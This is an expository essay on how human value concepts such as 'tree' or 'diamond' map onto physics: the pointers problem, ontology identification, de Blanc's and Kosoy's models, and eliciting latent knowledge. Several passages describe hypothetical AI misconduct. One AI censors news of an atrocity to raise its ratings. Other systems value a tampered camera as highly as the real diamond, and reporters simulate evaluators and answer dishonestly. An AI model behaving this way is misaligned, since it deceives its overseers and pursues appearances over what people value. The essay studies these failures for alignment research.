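# Human concepts of everyday objects and the physics beneath them: how trees and cars can be defined for a theory of values

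## Why human values refer to trees and cars, not quantum fields

People describe their surroundings in terms of objects such as trees, cars, dogs and other people. Physicists describe the same surroundings in terms of atoms and, at a deeper level, quantum fields. Each description has its own *ontology*, the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world. Philosophers have long asked how the everyday ontology relates to the physical one. The question is now also technical, because anyone who wants to give a machine an exact goal about trees or people has to say what physically counts as a tree or a person.

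The AI alignment researcher Wentworth (2020) posed this difficulty as a puzzle about human values in *The Pointers Problem*. AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. Wentworth starts from the fact that people had values before anyone knew of quantum fields, and still have them without knowing the complete state of anything, so their values cannot take complete physical states as input. Yet people also want the world itself to be good. Someone who cares about a friend wants the friend to be happy, not just to smile convincingly. Some of what people value may not even exist, which raises the question of what a helpful AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts if there are no ghosts.

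These facts are in tension. Nobody's values take physical states as input, although that would make it clear what satisfying them means. Nor do they take appearances, since a good enough trick would then satisfy them. That leaves the objects in a person's own picture of the world, so whether the values are satisfied depends on whether that picture matches anything. It may not, as when someone believes in ghosts. Wentworth even calls talk of one's values "actually being satisfied" a type error, the programmer's term for giving a function the wrong kind of input.

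### Values as a function of things nobody observes

Wentworth makes the puzzle precise by replacing the human with an idealised agent. The agent has a *world-model*, which it uses to predict what it will observe and what its actions will do. Some variables in the model are *observables*, whose values the agent reads directly from its data, such as the amount of light reaching each point of the eye. The rest are *latent variables*, which the agent has to infer, such as whether there is a tree behind a wall, which it might infer from leaves on the pavement.

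Latent variables include more than hidden objects. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* (2026), a primer on this line of work, points out that even a ball in plain view is a latent variable, because the eye detects only patches of colour and the brain constructs the ball from them. Atoms are latent too, because no viewer, however good at reasoning, could work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it.

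The agent's values take the form of a *utility function*, which gives each possible state of the world a number for how good it is. A gardener who cares only about one tree might give 1 to states in which it lives and 0 to the others. Since the agent rarely knows the state, it picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility,

E[u | a] = Σ P(x | a) · u(x),

where *x* runs over the possible values of the variables in its model. If the tree has a 90% chance of living with water and a 40% chance without, watering scores 0.9 and neglect 0.4.

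This formula doesn't require the agent to ever learn how things turned out. In a later review of his essay, Wentworth imagines paying someone to engrave a name on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. The buyer cares whether the name is on the plaque and would be upset to learn it was left off, but might never find out.

The agent also doesn't have to think about everything it values. Suppose total utility is a sum of many terms, one for each person in the world, and today's decision affects only the third person's term. The agent can compare its options on that term and ignore the others. Someone can therefore value the happiness of people they will never meet or even think of. An observer also cannot recover a person's values from behaviour alone, even if the person is perfectly rational, because choices that never affect a stranger give no evidence of how much the stranger matters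 to that person.

Wentworth uses this apparatus to define the *pointers problem*, the problem of determining which functions of which variables in the environment, or in another world-model, correspond to the latent variables in an agent's world-model, if any do, and what "correspond" means. The name comes from how latent variables seem from within. When a person thinks of a tree, the thought seems to point to something in the outside world, not to a variable in a model. If a person's utility is u(λ), where λ stands for latent variables such as "tree", and *s* is the physical state of the world, the goal is to find a function *f* with λ = f(s). Then u(f(s)) would measure how good the actual world is by that person's standards.

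The theory of rational agents does not guarantee that *f* exists. *How We Picture Bayesian Agents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) describes an agent built to believe that it lives in Conway's Game of Life, a simulated grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The agent wants as many "gliders" (small patterns that travel across the grid) as possible. It is then connected to a light sensor and a motor in an office. Its predictions fail constantly and its goal refers to nothing in the room, but it breaks no rule of Bayesian reasoning. Wentworth and Lorell regard human belief in spirits as a milder case of the same problem. They think that most latent variables in most people's models correspond to something, and they treat this as an empirical fact that needs explaining.

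Wentworth argues that "tree" plausibly refers to something because the concept has predictive power that does not come from the human's model alone. An alien with a very different world-model could still notice that a certain pattern recurs across the Earth, and that examining one instance gives information about the others. This argument does not yet identify what "tree" refers to.

### Hidden atrocities and missing ghosts

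Wentworth's main example is an AI that tries to learn what people want by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is under way in an obscure country. Unless the AI already treats the genocide as important, the pictures will probably not show it, and people will rank that world about as high as one without the genocide. If a few pictures do show mass graves, most likely from news broadcasts, people will rank that world low.

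Suppose a rater gives 0 to a world without an atrocity and −100 to a world with one, and assumes a 1% chance that ordinary-looking pictures hide an atrocity. A peaceful world and a world with a hidden atrocity then both get −1, while a world with a reported atrocity gets −100. Starting from the reported atrocity, an AI that maximises ratings gains 99 points whether it stops the killing or the news coverage, so it will censor the news if that is easier.

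Wentworth notes that we already assume a solution to the pointers problem when we say, as is natural, that the AI has optimised people's *estimate* of their utility instead of their actual utility. An estimate can only be wrong if there is a true value for it to differ from.

Asking people to rank the AI's possible actions instead of pictures of the results does not remove the difficulty. People lack the processing power to foresee all of an action's effects, and their world-models may be too inaccurate to predict them anyway. Those models may not include some actions at all, just as a premodern thinker's world-model did not include genetic engineering.

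Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, explains that even if there are no ghosts to be unhappy, an AI still has to decide what to do with the values people based on them. In Demski's example, almost everyone in a society tries to please the ghosts of their ancestors, and people justify honesty, diligence and the ban on killing relatives by appeal to those ghosts. A member who learns that there are no ghosts might drop the explanation and keep the morals. They might instead drop every value that rested on ghosts and keep only what remains, such as physical pleasure and beauty. Or they might try to work out which values would have developed anyway and which ones the belief had warped.

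An AI with a good enough model of this person could predict how they would change their mind, but that prediction would not settle how they ought to change it. Demski argues that the person may not trust their reaction in advance and may want help thinking it through.

### Microstates, macrostates and information

The function *f* from physical states to "tree" is a *coarse-graining*, a function that sends each microstate to a macrostate. A *microstate* is a complete description of a system, and a *macrostate* is a coarser description that many microstates share. For a gas in a box, the microstate is the position and velocity of every particle, and the temperature is a macrostate.

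*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski, 2020) rejects the view that the world is made of some basic stuff, that everything there is to know about the world is a set of statements about that stuff, and that a utility function should be computable from those statements. This view can make it seem obvious that "tree" must be a coarse-graining of physics. One reason to doubt it is that if the basic stuff is defined by current physics, the inputs to everybody's values change whenever physics does.

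The proposals for defining *f* repeatedly use four quantities from information theory, all of which can be illustrated with a small garden. A gardener has planted a tree in one of eight plots, each equally likely. Four plots are in the sunny half of the garden and four are in the shady half.

*Entropy* measures uncertainty about a variable: H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x). The entropy of the plot is 3 bits, the number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions needed to find the tree. *Conditional entropy*, H(X | Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains on average once Y is known. Learning which half the tree is in leaves four possible plots, so 2 bits of uncertainty remain. The conditional entropy of the half given the plot is 0, because the plot determines the half.

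*Mutual information*, I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), is the amount by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. Learning X reduces uncertainty about Y by the same amount. The mutual information here is 3 − 2 = 1 bit. It is zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x)), compares two probability distributions over the same possibilities. It is the average number of extra bits needed to encode an outcome using Q when P is correct. Suppose a neighbour saw the gardener digging and correctly gives plots 1 and 2 a probability of one half each, while a stranger gives each of the eight plots one eighth. If P is the neighbour's distribution and Q is the stranger's, the divergence is log₂(4) = 2 bits. If the roles are reversed, it is infinite, because the neighbour's distribution gives zero probability to six plots that might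 hold the tree. Mutual information is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true joint distribution of two variables and the one they would have if they were independent.

If "tree" is a function of the physical state, then the conditional entropy H(tree | microstate) is zero, while H(microstate | tree) is enormous because very many arrangements of atoms make a tree. H(tree | video feed) is greater than zero, and an AI that controls the video can exploit the remaining uncertainty. When the alien examines one tree, the information it gains about the next is the mutual information between them.

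None of this determines which function is the right one, because *any* coarse-graining has zero conditional entropy given the microstate, even an absurd one such as "is a tree or weighs an even number of grams". Some further criterion is needed to explain why "tree" belongs in a description of the world and the absurd category does not.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

Why human values refer to trees can be treated as a question about human psychology. A brain is much smaller than the world it models and cannot track every atom, so it has to compress. This explains why people use some coarse description of the world, but not why they use one made up of objects like trees and cars, or why a two-year-old already has the concepts "ball" and "dog".

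One can also ask whether a category would be there for any observer to find, or exists only because minds of a certain kind sort things that way. Predictive success alone does not settle this. Wentworth and Lorell point out that one can model the rolls of a loaded die as the product of a hidden "bias", or as a series of rolls with complicated correlations and no hidden variable, and the predictions are identical. The question matters more in Demski's example of depression. People speak of depression as one underlying condition that produces the symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of phenomena that reinforce one another, with no underlying condition. Treating depression as a hidden variable may be convenient for prediction, but people who do so also want to be rid of it, so they attach value to something that does not exist on these psychologists' view.

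Finally, someone may want a function that takes a physical description, or the internal state of another mind, and returns "tree" or "no tree". Constructing that function can remain an unsolved problem even after the other two questions are answered.

A reader commenting on *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026), an essay by the primer's author, doubts that "chair" is a natural category, because stools, rocking chairs and aeroplane seats share little beyond being suitable for one person to sit on. If the reader is right, it is easy to explain why people have the concept even though it matches no natural category. A usable function for "chair" may still exist, provided its inputs include a description of the human body.

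### Four tests for a proposed definition

A definition of "tree" that is to carry part of a theory of values has to do more than sort photographs correctly.

A definition of trees or cars for a theory of values should survive new physics. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online reference work on mathematics and AI alignment, notes that the accepted account of what matter is fundamentally made of is less than a century old and may change again. The standard example is a machine built to make diamonds whose goal treats atoms as basic objects, and which then discovers that atoms have parts. Humans face a similar problem when they hear that people are "mere atoms" and cannot find anything to care about in that description. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that, by default, a new theory of what things consist of should leave what we value unchanged,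 just as the Sun still rose every morning after people accepted heliocentric astronomy. This proposal does not specify how to construct a definition that meets that standard.

Borderline cases are a harder test of a definition than they appear, because some arise only when a theory breaks a valued object into parts. Once people understand minds as assemblies of abilities, they have to decide how much to care about a chimpanzee, which has only some of a person's abilities. Arbital compares this to a diamond-maker that learns about neutrons and must decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. Both decisions depend on values, even if the physical facts are clear. A definition that gave a sharp verdict in every case would therefore be suspect, because it would settle moral questions without anyone noticing. A better definition would mark such cases and leave them open.

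A definition should also make clear when a concept has no referent. A method that searches the physical world for the best match to "ghost" will find one, even though ghosts don't exist, and an AI would then try to make it happy. Demski therefore objects to treating the problem purely as finding the most faithful translation between two ontologies. Sometimes no good translation exists, and he wants the method to fail gracefully in those cases, ideally because of how the target is defined rather than through a patch added later.

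The last test of a definition is whether it can serve as the input to a goal. A rough definition may work in conversation but fail once a powerful system optimises for it, because the system will find cases where the definition and the concept differ. Demski imagines an AI that understands every symptom of depression and how they interact, but has no variable for depression itself. The AI must not aim to convince people that depression has been cured. It should not fall back on the cruder human model either, because it would then treat depression badly.

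Demski suggests that the AI should use whichever model, *according to human beliefs*, best tracks the thing people care about. A patient can trust an outstanding psychiatrist's judgement of depression above their own without understanding the psychiatrist's theory. The AI's estimate should correlate with the truth as humans conceive of it. If the target were agreement with people's own estimates, the AI could reach it by fooling them. This approach avoids the need for a complete translation between ontologies, but Demski acknowledges that it still requires people to say for themselves what would count as a more accurate account of a hidden variable that may not objectively exist.

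How much these tests show about a proposal depends on which concepts it is tested on. Wentworth and Lorell's best-known proposal is the "natural latent", a summary variable that meets two strict statistical conditions. *A Test Suite for Concepts* criticizes them for repeatedly using gases, dogs and trees as examples and very rarely discussing friendship, loyalty or goodness, though much of the debate about human values concerns such concepts. The essay proposes checking any formal account against a fixed list of examples, as programmers check their code against a set of tests. The list begins with balls, oranges and a box of gas, goes on to dogs in general and one dog named Fido, and ends with monogamy and consciousness.

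## Translating a goal from one description of the world to another

Researchers who study how to carry a goal from one ontology to another have often started with diamonds, which seem much easier to define than friendship or loyalty. Arbital's version of the problem is to write a program that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The amount of diamond is defined as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. The program has unlimited computing power and no competitors, so the main remaining difficulty is linking the goal to the world. According to Arbital, if nobody can specify this machine, probably nobody can specify one with more complicated values.

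### The diamond maximiser

The programmers may not know what diamond ultimately consists of. They can define a carbon atom by the six protons in its nucleus, and a proton by its quarks, but quarks may consist of something unknown. Arbital calls this problem the unknown substrate. Even programmers with a complete physics would face the problem of an unknown representation, because they would not know how the machine's world-model encodes diamond.

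AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent with unlimited computing power, shows how serious a problem an unknown representation can be. Its hypotheses are computer programs that take the agent's actions as input and output predictions of what the agent will sense and how much reward it will receive. AIXI gives the most weight to short programs that have predicted well. The programmers know what the outputs mean, because the outputs have to match the signal from, say, a webcam, but they do not know what anything else in the program means. Even if one of these programs contained a model of the world that was correct down to the last atom, there would be no general rule for finding the carbon in it.

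Arbital gives the extreme case of a program that predicts the webcam's input by simulating a universe in which an intelligent civilisation evolves, then inducing that civilisation to do the predicting. Applying a goal about diamonds to this program would require locating the civilisation, decoding its thoughts and finding its concept of diamond, if it had one. AIXI can therefore pursue only functions of its own sensory input. If its designers reward it for images of diamonds, it will put pictures of them in front of its webcam.

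An obvious remedy is to restrict the hypotheses to a format that the programmers understand. For example, programmers who know about atoms but not atomic nuclei might build an agent, which Arbital calls AIXI-atomic, that considers only universes of classical atoms. Its model records each atom's element as a number, such as 6 for carbon, and lists the atoms it bonds with. The agent can then easily measure diamond by counting the carbon atoms that are bonded to exactly four other atoms, all of them carbon. It uses a fixed rule to work out what its webcam would show in each simulated universe.

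The trouble starts when the agent sees the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics. Classical atoms do not behave that way by themselves, but they could form an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam. This is the simplest explanation that AIXI-atomic can represent, so the agent comes to believe it. On this hypothesis, the diamonds in our world are only data inside the computer, and the carbon that counts toward the agent's goal is outside the simulation. The agent will try to make diamond there, though according to Arbital it is not obvious what it would do.

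An agent that could represent quarks but did not care about anything made of them would behave exactly like AIXI-atomic, which cannot represent them. A universe with zero probability or constant utility adds the same amount to every action's expected utility, so it does not affect the agent's choice. AIXI-atomic therefore acts as if it cared only about diamonds whose carbon atoms have no parts.

A sensible agent would conclude that a carbon atom had always been a nucleus with six protons, and would go on making diamonds. Arbital calls re-attaching a goal to a new world-model in this way *utility rebinding*, and according to its entry, nobody has a formula for it.

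Even the common-sense rebinding doesn't settle how to treat carbon-14. A carbon-14 atom has six protons, like ordinary carbon, but eight neutrons instead of six, and it forms the same bonds. The old model represented both kinds of atom as "type 6", which could defensibly mean either "six protons" or "six protons and six neutrons". The old goal therefore doesn't determine whether a crystal of carbon-14 is worth as much as a crystal of carbon-12. Arbital suggests separating out the technical part of the problem, which is to build an agent that at least recognises carbon-12, detects that carbon-14 is a borderline case, and asks its programmers. But the agent also needs a definition of "programmer", and if that definition treats carbon atoms as basic objects, it fails at the same time as the definition of diamond.

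A commenter on the Arbital entry suspects that the problem is an artefact of the toy goal, since nobody would build a useful AI by writing out a model of the world and pointing to the diamonds in it. If a system instead learned from experience what "programmer" means, the same learning process could work out what programmers are under a new physics. The commenter still thinks that getting agents to care about the world outside their sensors is a real problem. The Arbital entry predicts that a realistic agent will run into the problem of translating its goal long before it discovers new physics, because it will first find more efficient ways to represent diamonds.

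### De Blanc's map between two small models

A formula for utility rebinding did exist for very small worlds. De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes an agent whose goal refers to the states of an old ontology, O₀, but which now believes a new one, O₁, is more accurate. Both ontologies are *finite state models*, which have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new hidden state with some probability, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends on that state.

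For each action *x*, the matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, with one column for each starting state. The matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. Subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models.

The agent needs a translation map φ from the new states to the old ones. The map runs backwards because the utility function U accepts only old states as input. It is also probabilistic, so a new state can correspond partly to one old state and partly to another. The utility of a new state *j* is then

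U₁(j) = Σᵢ U(i) · φᵢⱼ,

where φᵢⱼ is the probability that φ assigns to old state *i* when the new state is *j*.

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states. If the models are identical except for the labels, φ should match each state to its counterpart, and if they are almost identical, it should come close to doing so. To make this measurable, de Blanc adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones. Despite the notation, it need not be a true inverse.

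With both maps, each model can simulate the other. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, one can translate the new state into the old ontology, apply the action there, and translate the result back. The prediction should match what the new model says directly, and the same should hold in the other direction. Each model should also be able to reproduce the other's sensor readings. De Blanc therefore chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise the sum of four terms:

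Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

Here D is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences between corresponding columns, with the left matrix taken as correct. De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each sensor term, which makes the matrix sizes incompatible, but his description in words gives the terms above.

His example is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four cells. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. It found several solutions that no small step could improve, and the best of ten runs produced this φ:

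| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old goal gave a utility of 1 to old cell 4 and 0 to the rest, so the bottom row of the table is the new utility function. The agent should stand at the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

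The translation is less exact than this result suggests. Suppose the agent steps right from new cell 2 to new cell 3. The simulation through the old model goes from old cell 2 to old cell 3, which φ⁻¹ translates as new cell 3 with a probability of only 28% and as new cell 4 with 72%. This one prediction adds about 1.8 bits to the total divergence. De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other ontology and back nearly recovers the original state. That holds well for the ends of the corridor, but the new middle cell comes back as itself only 28% of the time.

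De Blanc tested the goal of standing in the cell at one end of the corridor, which the sensors identify uniquely. If the goal is instead to stand in the second cell, the second row of the table becomes the utility function. New cell 2 gets a utility of 1, the new middle cell gets 0.503, and the others get 0.

This number affects what the agent does. If it can either stand in the middle cell for certain or take a gamble that puts it in the second cell 40% of the time and at one of the ends otherwise, it will choose the middle cell, because 0.503 is more than 0.4. Someone who thought the middle cell worthless would take the gamble. Whether it is worthless depends on why anyone wanted the agent in the second cell. The middle cell fails completely if the point was to stand one step from a door at the left end, but it is a near miss and deserves some credit if the point was to stand about a third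 of the way along. De Blanc's procedure is given no information about these reasons. Its value of one half comes from the corridor's symmetry, since the middle cell is equally far from both ends and so resembles old cell 2 as much as old cell 3.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) raise a more worrying objection in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. If someone has tampered with the sensors so that one state of the world looks like another, de Blanc's criterion rewards a map that treats the two states as the same, because that map best reproduces the sensor readings.

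Suppose an old model has two states, "diamond present" and "diamond gone", and its camera shows a diamond 99% of the time in the first state and 1% of the time in the second. The new model adds a third state, in which a thief has taken the diamond and taped a photograph of it over the lens, so the camera always shows a diamond. The sensor term grows by about 6.6 bits if φ translates this state as "diamond gone", but by only about 0.01 bits if φ translates it as "diamond present". The transitions do not correct this if the photograph stays in place as reliably as the diamond would. The comparison therefore favors "diamond present", and the translated goal values the photograph as highly as the diamond.

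De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, says it becomes computationally intractable for large ontologies, and leaves open what to do when an agent's sensors change. He also suggests finding out how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

### Kosoy's fixed ontological model

Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, proposes a design in which the agent never has to rewrite its goal. The designer starts by fixing one *ontological model*, which consists of a set of states, a starting state, rules for how actions change the state, and a reward for each state. Every hypothesis the agent later considers must be a *refinement* of this model. A refinement can have many more states, but it includes a function *f* that maps each of them to a state of the ontological model. If *r* is the original reward function, the reward for a detailed state *s* is r(f(s)).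 The function *f* serves the same purpose as de Blanc's φ, but each hypothesis already includes it, so the agent does not have to search for a translation after switching hypotheses.

A gardener's ontological model might have two states, "tree alive" with a reward of 1 and "tree dead" with a reward of 0. Under its rules, a dead tree stays dead and a living tree may die in any year. A botanist's hypothesis could split "tree alive" into "alive in moist soil", with a 10% chance of dying each year, and "alive in dry soil", with a 60% chance. The function *f* maps both to "tree alive". This hypothesis is a legitimate refinement only if the ontological model leaves the chance of dying unspecified. If the designer had fixed the chance at 10%, no refinement could include dry soil, and the agent could never learn that watering matters.

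Kosoy therefore states the rules of the ontological model as sets of probability distributions, where an ordinary model would use a single distribution. *Infra-Bayesianism*, which Kosoy helped to develop, is a theory of how agents can learn and act on such deliberately incomplete beliefs. The ontological model never changes, but it leaves enough unspecified to fit many possible worlds, including ones whose physics its designer did not anticipate.

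The construction still needs the right *f*, which an agent cannot always learn from observation. Suppose that the fixed model of the corridor has four cells, and its only rule is that a step moves the agent by at most one cell in the chosen direction. The five-cell corridor then refines this model in at least two ways, because *f* can map the new middle cell to old cell 2 or to old cell 3. Both hypotheses predict the same observations. If the goal is to stand in old cell 2, the middle cell is worth 1 under the first hypothesis and 0 under the second. An agent that considers them equally likely will value the middle cell at one half, however much it explores the corridor. Kosoy lists as an open question what an agent can be guaranteed to learn when several hypotheses make the same predictions.

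To transfer a goal from a person to an AI, Kosoy would give the AI the person's prior beliefs as well as their utility function. This raises the question of how the AI could do better than a person who already acts almost optimally on those beliefs. Kosoy answers that the AI has different ways of observing and acting. For example, it may have access to a programmable computer, which in effect lets it consider hypotheses too complex for the person.

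Kosoy also mentions *infra-Bayesian physicalism* as a possible alternative. In this theory, an agent's utility depends on which computations the universe runs, whatever the universe is made of. The agent's goals can therefore concern latent variables without referring to a particular physics. Kosoy is unsure, however, whether the theory describes humans reasonably well.

### Demski and Wentworth on imposed correspondences

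Demski also wants an AI to use the person's prior, for a different reason. Suppose an AI has a perfect copy of someone's utility function but believes the moon is made of blue cheese. It may make plans the person has no reason to trust, even though those plans aim at exactly what the person values. If the person does have good reason to trust the AI's model, an AI that starts from the person's prior will come to trust that model too. Demski concludes that including the prior loses nothing.

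Demski's proposal concerns the beliefs that people would endorse on reflection, rather than those one could extract from their behaviour or brains. The distinction matters because human beliefs are often muddled or false, which can make the proposal sound alarming. Demski also objects to imposing a general method for matching up two world-models from outside, because he wants the method to be one that people endorse. People have plenty of experience with discovering that things they value don't exist, and he wants an AI to learn which ways of dealing with such discoveries they endorse.

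Wentworth agrees that the best solution would need this kind of philosophical work, but he thinks a general method for finding correspondences probably exists. Where nothing corresponds, as with ghosts, the method should report an error, as a program does when it cannot find a file. Wentworth expects errors to be rare if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, meaning that different minds in the same environment tend to form the same concepts. He accepts that there is no obviously correct way to handle the remaining errors.

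No method described so far meets Wentworth's condition. De Blanc's procedure always returns some map, however poor. Treating a large remaining divergence as an error might catch the new middle cell of the corridor, but it would miss the photograph taped over the lens, because the wrong translation there leaves almost no divergence.

### Training a system to translate

De Blanc and Kosoy both assume that someone can write down the states of the model. Modern AI systems learn their internal models from data, in a form that developers cannot easily read, so developers would have to train a translator as well. The Alignment Research Center's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The report itself, by Christiano and colleagues, calls the wider problem *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK),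 which means getting an AI to report what it knows about things that people cannot observe.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of an AI that protects a diamond in a high-tech vault. A component called the predictor uses the video so far and a possible plan to predict what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out a plan whose video they rate highly. Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor's internal state must contain information about the tampering, or it could not have predicted the video. Developers therefore train another component, the reporter, to read that internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

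A reporter could answer such questions in two ways. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into human ones. A person might have one variable for the location of the diamond, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "abroad", while the predictor might have a separate variable for what is at each point in space. The direct translator finds the diamond among those points and gives the matching human value. A *human simulator* uses only the plan and the video to predict what a person would conclude from them. If a fake diamond would fool the person, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

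Training may not favour the direct translator. If people label 1,000 scenes simple enough for them to understand and get every one right, both reporters score 1,000. If people mislabel ten, the human simulator copies the mistakes and still scores 1,000, while the direct translator scores 990.

One response is to improve the labels. Someone who operates the vault and deliberately tries to fool observers knows what happened, so they can label it correctly, and AI assistants could help people understand more kinds of tampering. Christiano and colleagues even consider letting people adopt whatever world-model predicts best. But that model might contain no variable for "diamond", so people would still have to work out what it implies about diamonds, which is the problem they were trying to solve.

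Developers could also try to penalise the human simulator by preferring simple reporters. This might help because the human simulator has to contain a complete model of human reasoning, while the direct translator needs only a dictionary between the two ontologies. But the dictionary grows as the ontologies get further apart. Counting the people in a room takes a fairly simple translator if the predictor represents the world as solid bodies, a more complex one if it uses molecules, and a still more complex one if it uses atoms or quantum fields. The model of human reasoning stays the same size, so at some point the human simulator may become the simpler reporter.

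Another proposal is to favour reporters that can answer from early stages of the predictor's calculations. The predictor has to compute that a robber takes the diamond before it computes what the camera shows, so the truth should be available before the human's opinion of the video. Christiano and colleagues describe a counterexample in which a robber disables the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is disabled, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether the robber will take it. A reporter can therefore be faster than an honest one if it answers "safe" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so.

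The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state, since a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same. A dishonest reporter can get around this by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to choose which situation to report, from among those a person would consider consistent with the video.

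Christiano and colleagues want a method that works however the predictor represents the world, so they reject a proposal as soon as they can describe one coherent case in which it fails. These counterexamples therefore do not show that a rejected proposal will fail on real systems. In 2021 Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that some method works even in the worst case.

The essay *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* applies the same reasoning to trees. People have a procedure for judging whether something is a tree, and a convincing fake can fool it. A system that learns to predict people will benefit from modelling this procedure, because the procedure determines what people say and do when they look at a fake. The system benefits much less from modelling what people would call a tree after unlimited study of biology, and that ideal may not be well defined. If developers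 then use people's judgements to train the system to value trees, convincing fakes will satisfy its goal.

Asking the system in plain English for what is "actually" a tree does not remove the difficulty. The essay compares this to a person in a room with a computer that simulates the surroundings molecule by molecule. The person may understand the question perfectly and still find it hard to locate a tree among the molecules. The main hope in the essay is that something close to the real concept of a tree is also useful in the AI's own ontology, which would make the translation short.

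### Results from 2026

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, formalize the worry about human simulators as theorems. They count an answer as honest if it gives the value that the agent itself considers most probable. An "evaluation simulator" instead gives the value that its evaluator considers most probable. In one example, an agent learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is correct, the agent could learn to predict either whether the code works or what the engineer would say. These predictions differ only when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

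The theorems concern agents that perform optimally under every change in their environment. If the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every such agent is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, the outcome depends on the training method. A method that selects agents only by capability may produce an evaluation simulator, so it cannot guarantee honesty.

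Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so the difficulty arises even when no translation between ontologies is needed. When the variables differ, they leave open what an honest answer would be if the variable in the question corresponds to nothing in the agent's model. The result for perfect training feedback establishes a risk, not a certainty, and it does not rule out methods that use an agent's internal workings to favour honest agents over equally capable dishonest ones. The penalties that Christiano and colleagues considered were attempts at such a method.

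*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to draw out what a language model knows by varying the quality of its supervision. The model is trained to respond to evaluators of varying reliability, and developers then ask it to respond as it would to an ideal evaluator. The model should learn how good answers change as evaluators improve and continue that pattern beyond the evaluators used in training. But the training data can fix the pattern only up to the best evaluator available, so a model that took "ideal" to mean "as good as the best evaluator so far" would also fit the data.

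### Extending concepts from a few easy cases

Christiano and colleagues limit their problem to questions with unambiguous answers. Even so, the human concept and the AI's may differ greatly. An AI might describe a chair as a set of constantly changing fields, but if someone asks whether it is the same chair as a minute ago, the AI should still say yes. If a person has secretly replaced the chair with a copy, the AI should not explain the chair's unchanged appearance by saying that nothing has happened to it.

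A harder example involves people who believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu. If ten guests fall ill after a party because of a virus, Christiano and colleagues would intuitively like an AI to say that miasma was present, because something real produces the pattern that people explain by miasma. If instead a poisoner used the guest list to poison all ten, the AI should say that there was no miasma. They regard this case as too fuzzy to count decisively against any method, but it suggests that a false theory can contain a concept still worth translating.

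Researchers who responded to the report have debated whether any automatic procedure could safely extend human concepts from a finite set of easy examples. In the sceptical argument, the reporter must be *conservative*, meaning it never answers yes when the true answer is no, although it may answer no when the true answer is yes. It must also be *helpful*, meaning it answers yes in at least one case outside the easy set that people can label themselves.

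Developers could repeat a procedure that always found such reporters. They could add the newly answered cases to the training data, train another reporter on the larger set, and combine it with the old one so that the pair answers yes whenever either does. The pair is still conservative, because neither reporter ever answers yes wrongly. As long as developers can keep finding predictors with useful enough internal calculations, the process can stop only when the combined reporter answers yes in every case where yes is correct. Developers would then have used a finite set of labels for "Is the diamond in the vault?" to produce a system that answers the question correctly in every case, however strange.

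The sceptics find this implausible, because some strange cases require decisions about values and the labels contain no information about values. They imagine surgery that turns a pet dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ looks healthy, but the dog starves because its body can no longer use any food on Earth. The same operation on a diamond harms nothing that people value in diamonds. A procedure that extends "healthy dog" and "diamond in the vault" correctly would have to treat the same geometric change differently, depending on what people want from dogs and diamonds.

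This does not prove impossibility, because the sceptics found no formal contradiction and did not show that repeating the process would eventually produce a perfect system. Their critics reply that the system does not need an answer for every case. If a plan takes the diamond apart molecule by molecule and reassembles it, the reporter can output "ambiguous", and the AI can choose a plan that keeps the diamond safe in the ordinary way. One critic adds that the sceptics exclude ambiguous questions when they define the problem but rely on them when they draw their conclusion about values.

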